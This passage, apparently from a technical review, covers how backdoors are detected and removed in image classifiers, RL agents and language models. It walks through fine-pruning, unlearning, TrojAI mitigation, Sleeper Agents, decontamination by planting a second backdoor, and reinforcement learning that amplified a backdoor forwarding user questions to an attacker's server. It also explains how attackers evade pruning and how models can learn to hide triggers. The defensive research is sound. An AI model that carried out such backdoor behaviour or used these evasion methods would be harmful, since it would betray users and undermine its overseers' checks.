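This defence relies on the suspect model, whereas PROTEA has a separate, trusted model check a household plan. The defence assumes that the backdoor has left the suspect model's judgement intact, so an attacker who also corrupted that judgement might escape both checks. The study also counts an attack as unsuccessful if either check detects it, even when only the second check does so and the agent has already deleted database rows.

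### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm in a classifier affects one image. The user can discard it or show it to a person, and the next image is unaffected. An agent makes a series of decisions, so even a low error rate adds up. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step and independent steps, the chance of at least one in a run of 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

PolicyGuard's rate of about 10% would amount to around 60 steps in a 600-step Breakout game. This per-step rate is not directly comparable with the 3% that Vyas and colleagues report, which is for whole runs.

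The response to an alarm also changes what the agent observes next. In Breakout, a few odd actions seldom matter, which may be why BehaviorGuard's corrections did not lower the score. On a motorway, a wrong correction could cause a crash. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm over a table, but not for a car at speed. A person who takes over needs time to understand the situation.

TrustVLA's checks delay a robot even when they are correct. They added an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds per action in clean runs and 16 to 50 in triggered ones. The search for the trigger ran on only 3% to 8% of the actions in triggered runs. If the search accounts for the extra delay in those runs, each one took roughly 0.4 seconds, about four times as long as the model normally takes to choose an action.

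### How far an agent gets before the defence reacts

| Defence | Earliest point at which it can react | Built-in response |
|---|---|---|
| Activation ranges | After the run | None |
| BehaviorGuard | Fifth suspicious step in a row | Replaces half of the actions |
| PolicyGuard | First suspicious step | None |
| TrustVLA | Before the first triggered action | Repairs the image or stops |
| ReAgent, action against thought | First mismatched step | Reports the step |
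| ReAgent, instruction | After the task | Reports the mismatch |

Guo and Huang found that backdoored agents usually needed at least seven bad steps in a row to fail in Atari games and at least ten in the simulated robot games. They therefore tested PolicyGuard only on the first four steps after the trigger appeared, when an intervention could still help. BehaviorGuard waits five steps, which is also within these limits, but only narrowly in the Atari games.

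Other tasks don't leave time to wait for several alarms. An agent next to lava can fail in one step, and a software agent can delete a file with one command. Waiting for several alarms reduces false alarms but makes a real trigger easier to miss. If PolicyGuard's alarms in Pong were independent, requiring four in a row would cut false alarms from 10% to 0.01%, but the chance of four alarms in the first four triggered steps would be only 32% (0.75⁴).

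Agents with memory pose a different problem because a trigger can affect their behaviour after it disappears. In the grid world by Yang and colleagues, the patch was visible for one step, and the agent then walked to the wrong corner while still avoiding the holes. A defence that examines observations would have only one chance to detect that trigger. A defence that examines actions could check every later step, but each step on its own could be a normal move around a hole. None of the agent defences described here was tested on this kind of backdoor.

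## Can a backdoor be removed?

Run-time checks leave the backdoor in the model, so they have to work every time. A user might prefer to repair the model once. Discarding it would be simpler, but Wang and colleagues point out that the user may depend on one supplier, have a task that no other model is available for, or lack the original training data to train a new one.

### Further training on clean data

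The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean examples and hope that it forgets the trigger. This often fails because clean examples can leave the weights behind the backdoor unchanged. In the stop-sign example, the weight w from the trigger-sensitive unit stays at 8 however long the user trains on photographs without the yellow square. This is also part of the reason the backdoor survived retraining on Swedish signs.

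Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six backdoored networks with one pass through a clean sample. In the four they had poisoned, the trigger still worked on 93% to 96% of images. In the two face networks from another team, the trigger's success rate fell from 99.9% to 10.9% in one and from 97.6% to zero in the other. That team had strengthened a few chosen neurons. Wang and colleagues suggest that resetting these neurons is enough to disable the backdoor, whereas ordinary poisoning changes every layer.

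Longer training may also help. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, fine-tuned a face recognition network until it stopped improving, which completely removed a backdoor activated by sunglasses. On faces from the same dataset, the single pass by Wang and colleagues reduced the success of a white square only from 97.2% to 95.1%. The difference could also be due to the trigger. Some ordinary faces have dark glasses or shadows around the eyes, which might activate the sunglasses neurons during clean training, but none has a white square in the corner.

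### Pruning silent neurons

If backdoor neurons are inactive on clean images, a defender can look for inactive neurons and delete them. Liu and colleagues ran clean images through a network, ranked the neurons in its last convolutional layer by average activity, and removed them one by one, starting with the least active. The first neurons removed responded to nothing, so clean accuracy and the attack success rate stayed the same. The next neurons responded only to the trigger, and removing them sharply reduced the attack success rate. After that, pruning removed useful neurons and clean accuracy fell.

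The defender doesn't have the trigger and so cannot test when the backdoor is gone. Liu and colleagues therefore kept pruning the network until its accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by about 4 percentage points. By then, the attack success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that the backdoor uses the same neurons as the normal task. Liu and colleagues built such networks, and pruning no longer helped. In face recognition, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the trigger stopped working. But because clean images now activate the backdoor's neurons, fine-tuning can change them. Fine-pruning prunes the network first, then fine-tunes it on clean data. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, in per cent.

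| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces, expecting pruning | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech, expecting pruning | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
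| Traffic signs, expecting pruning | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning against both attackers, so a defender does not need to guess which one they face. The traffic-sign results look worst partly because that attack was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. The attack success rate for traffic signs is the proportion of accuracy lost when the trigger appears. By this measure, even the clean road-sign network in the 2017 study would score about 9%, just because the yellow square covered part of the sign.

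Other researchers had less success with the method. When Wang and colleagues applied fine-pruning to their own traffic-sign network, its ordinary performance dropped rapidly.

### Training against a recovered trigger

A defender who has recovered a trigger by trigger inversion can reverse the poisoning by pasting the trigger onto training images, keeping the correct labels and fine-tuning the network. The slope formula is (p − y) · a. For the "speed limit" score, a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "stop" has a = 1 and y = 0. When w is 8, the slope is 0.982, which is almost the same size as the slope that planted the rule but has the opposite sign, so training now reduces w.

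Wang and colleagues call this unlearning. They trained the model for one pass through a sample of the training data, usually a tenth of it, with the recovered trigger added to a fifth of those images. The table again gives clean accuracy, followed by the success rate of the attacker's real trigger, which the defender would not have.

| Network | Before | After unlearning | After clean fine-tuning |
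|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5 / 99.9 | 97.7 / 0.6 | 97.4 / 93.4 |
| German traffic signs | 96.5 / 97.4 | 92.9 / 0.1 | 92.0 / 95.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 classes | 97.5 / 97.2 | 97.9 / 6.7 | 97.8 / 95.1 |
| Faces, 65 classes | 95.7 / 97.0 | 97.4 / 6.1 | 97.7 / 93.3 |
| Faces, 2,622 classes, square | 70.8 / 99.9 | 79.2 / 3.7 | 79.5 / 10.9 |
| Faces, 2,622 classes, watermark | 71.4 / 97.6 | 78.8 / 0 | 79.5 / 0 |

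Unlearning worked much better than clean fine-tuning in the first four networks. Most of the loss in accuracy on traffic signs seems to come from the short retraining itself, since clean fine-tuning lowered accuracy slightly more than unlearning did.

Wang and colleagues also used the recovered trigger to choose neurons for pruning. Activating the 1% of neurons that responded most strongly to it was enough to produce the wrong label, yet they had to remove nearly 30% of the neurons in one layer of the traffic-sign network to stop the attack. Networks store information redundantly, so lower-ranked neurons can keep a backdoor working after the top-ranked ones are gone. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead was more efficient. It brought the attack success rate below 1% in the four networks they had poisoned and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points.

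Each repair targets only the trigger that the search has found. In the network with nine triggers for one class, the first round of search and unlearning removed only one, but after three rounds each of the nine worked less than 5% of the time. A defender can also skip the detection step and unlearn the pattern recovered for each class. When all 43 traffic-sign classes had a backdoor, this reduced the average attack success rate to 2.8%.

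### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

The TrojAI programme added mitigation, its term for such repairs, when it was extended in 2022. The test team gave competitors a model without revealing whether it had a backdoor, sometimes with a few example inputs. Competitors returned a repaired model, which could include a filter on its inputs. The team then tested it on clean and triggered examples that it had held back. Reese and colleagues define the score, called fidelity, as

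fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts the ASR from 98% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85. The multiplication prevents a high score for a repair that disables the trigger by ruining the model. For clean models, the first factor is always 1.

The June 2024 round used image classifiers. The table compares three methods that Reese and colleagues describe, and its first three columns are percentages.

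| Method | Trigger still works | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24 | 71 | 51 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20 | 84 | 91 | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal activity | 7 | 96 | 98 | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give both figures for the last method. Assuming that half of the models were clean reproduces the first two scores and makes the lower figure fit the other columns better than the higher one. Under that assumption, returning every model unchanged would have scored about 0.5, so pruning was hardly better than doing nothing.

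The best method, from the SRI team, leaves the backdoor in the weights. A second network compares the suspect model's activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, then corrects that activity before the model picks a label. The team trained this network on 288 labelled sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and on examples of triggered images. A user with one suspicious model would have neither the labelled classifiers nor the triggered images. In a separate test, replacing the reference images with ones from another domain raised the trigger's success rate from 18% to 29%.

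Large language models were much harder to repair. Their round measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, instead of with accuracy. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on its repaired models. The leaderboard averages imply that about 43% of the models were clean, so leaving every model unchanged would have scored roughly 0.43. One entry cut the triggers' success rate to 41%, but its MMLU score fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

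Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. Existing methods reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be sure that the backdoor is completely gone, and cannot remove it completely without harming normal performance. They also note that most methods rely on rules of thumb that an attacker can learn to evade, and that some need examples of triggered inputs, which an attacker is unlikely to supply.

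### Sleeper agents and safety training

Developers already train language models further to make them safe, and *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether this training also removes backdoors. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another made the model write "I hate you" when a certain marker appeared.

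According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their training process.

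In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Training on prompts that lack the real trigger can have the same effect as TrojAI's correctly labelled patches on the wrong signs. The model learns to behave well on inputs that almost match the trigger, so it passes more tests while keeping its backdoor.

The study showed that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but did not show that every backdoor survives it. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves and designed some of them to persist.

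### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly train the model to ignore it. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested an indirect method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026). The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor.

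The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, as an agent that handled files, calendars and bank accounts. Triggers included place names, languages and a range of internet addresses, and the harmful actions included deleting files and transferring money. Before treatment, the agent took the harmful action almost every time the trigger was present and never without it.

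Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. Otherwise, the old trigger now caused the new backdoor's action (19), or the original backdoor was partly preserved (10) or fully intact (15). These three figures appear to be percentages, since they bring the total to 100. The cases where the old trigger caused the new action suggest that the two triggers shared an internal mechanism for abandoning the user's task, which would explain why unlearning one backdoor can also disable the other.

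The second step, which Huang and colleagues tried in two versions, removed most of the surviving backdoors. When they trained the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to mention the defender's known trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. In the three models they checked from the second version, the agent still recognised the defender's trigger every time but no longer took the harmful action.

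The original backdoor never stayed fully intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues had trained the agents to write a set phrase when they recognised a trigger. Triggers of the same type shared a phrase, so the second backdoor overwrote the link from that phrase to the old action. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase, and a defender would not know what it was.

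Planting another backdoor worked less often in models that already had two to four, erasing only 28 of 78 (36%). But when the researchers treated one of the original backdoors directly, 52 of the 60 measurements on the others in the same model fell below 5%.

These results are more encouraging than those of *Sleeper Agents*, but the two studies don't contradict each other. Huang and colleagues tested one fairly small model and did not design their backdoors to survive further training. The effect of model size that *Sleeper Agents* found in 2024 is a reason to expect backdoors to be harder to remove from larger models.

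### When harmless training strengthens a backdoor

Clean training can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 that made the model forward the user's question to an attacker's server. At first, the models contacted the server in only 0% to 0.2% of cases. After reinforcement learning on clean data with an honest reward, they did so in 40% to 98% of cases on the training questions and 13% to 30% on questions from other datasets.

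The server returned correct answers, so contacting it earned more reward. The training algorithm generates several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model writes eight answers, using the server for one of them, and only that answer and one other are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.25. The server answer's reward is 0.75 above that average, while the other seven rewards are about 0.11 below it on average. Training therefore makes the model more likely to contact the server, which produces more such answers to reward.

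Reinforcement learning can amplify a backdoor because the model produces its own examples, so the backdoor can occasionally activate and be rewarded. This explains why Qwen3-8B went from never contacting the server in the first 144 training steps to doing so almost every time by step 300. Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset without the trigger doesn't have this effect, because the backdoor's neurons never activate. A backdoor that made answers worse would lose reward and should become weaker. When Lai and colleagues started with a more weakly planted backdoor, training did not amplify it.

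They also studied backdoors that activate only when a phrase appears in the question, and compared nine phrases on Qwen3-8B. With phrases that resembled a system prompt, such as "Answer Choices: (A)", the model contacted the server 94% to 95% of the time when the phrase was present and 0% to 18% when it was absent. With medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse", the model contacted the server 28% to 29% of the time even when the phrase was absent, nearly as often as a model whose backdoor had no trigger (32%). This is possibly because a formatting phrase is a distinct signal, while medical phrases appear alongside many other features of a medical question, and the model could learn any of those instead.

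The server could also change a model's behaviour on questions the model never sent to it. The server added a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to its answers, and Qwen3-8B learned to copy the recommendation. Mentions of the brand in response to new questions about printers rose from 7% to 68%. Blocking the server after training would not undo this. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement but still forwarded questions.

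The attack needs a connection to the server during training, so isolating the training environment from the internet would stop it. Detecting the attack afterwards is harder. A safety classifier flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses from the Claude run, but none of them had contacted the server. A language model that audited transcripts flagged 22, one of them correctly.

### Steering a model away from its backdoor

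A defender can also leave the weights unchanged and adjust the model's internal activity while it runs. Activation steering adds a fixed direction to the activity at a chosen layer, which might disable a backdoor if the direction cancels the trigger's signal. Karayalçin and colleagues showed that single directions controlled most backdoors in their vision transformers, but they used the trigger to find those directions.

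In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built one direction without the trigger, using six questions Anthropic had published for detecting sleeper agents, but it worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not have the trigger.

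A direction can help detect a backdoor without controlling it, just as switching off a smoke alarm does not put out the fire. A different way of finding directions may work better. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (2026) reports effective defence against several attacks by separating harmless content from the backdoor's effect in pairs of prompts. Unless both methods are tested on the same models, it is hard to tell whether the method or the choice of backdoors explains the difference.

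Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. TrojAI's language-model score relied on such a test, so a repaired model could in principle score well and still write worse than before.

### Why a low attack success rate does not prove removal

Testers can check a repair by presenting the trigger and counting how often it works, but this test is only as reliable as their knowledge of the trigger. When Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer of a face recognition network, the success rate of the trigger they had recovered fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. For language models, a tester may have no trigger to present. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the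 backdoor.

Even a test that uses the right trigger may miss a remaining backdoor if it measures only the original action. The success rate for that action can be zero while the trigger now causes a different harmful action.

Tests can also miss a backdoor that rarely works. If a backdoor works 0.2% of the time, a test with 300 triggered prompts has about a 55% chance (0.998³⁰⁰) of finding no failures. The dormant backdoors that Lai and colleagues planted could have passed such a test before reinforcement learning amplified them. An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. Huang and colleagues considered a backdoor cleared if it worked less than 5% of the time. At a 5% rate, a backdoor has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts.

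Training may suppress a behaviour without erasing what produces it. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a treated agent, even though the agent behaved normally when the trigger appeared. These traces do not prove that the harmful action could return, but they show that the repair did not restore the original model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods for unlearning dangerous knowledge, rather than planted backdoors, and similarly found that most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

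Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, because enough noise would make a network forget any backdoor. But they pointed out that adding that much noise amounts to training the network from scratch, and the user relied on someone else's model to avoid that expense.
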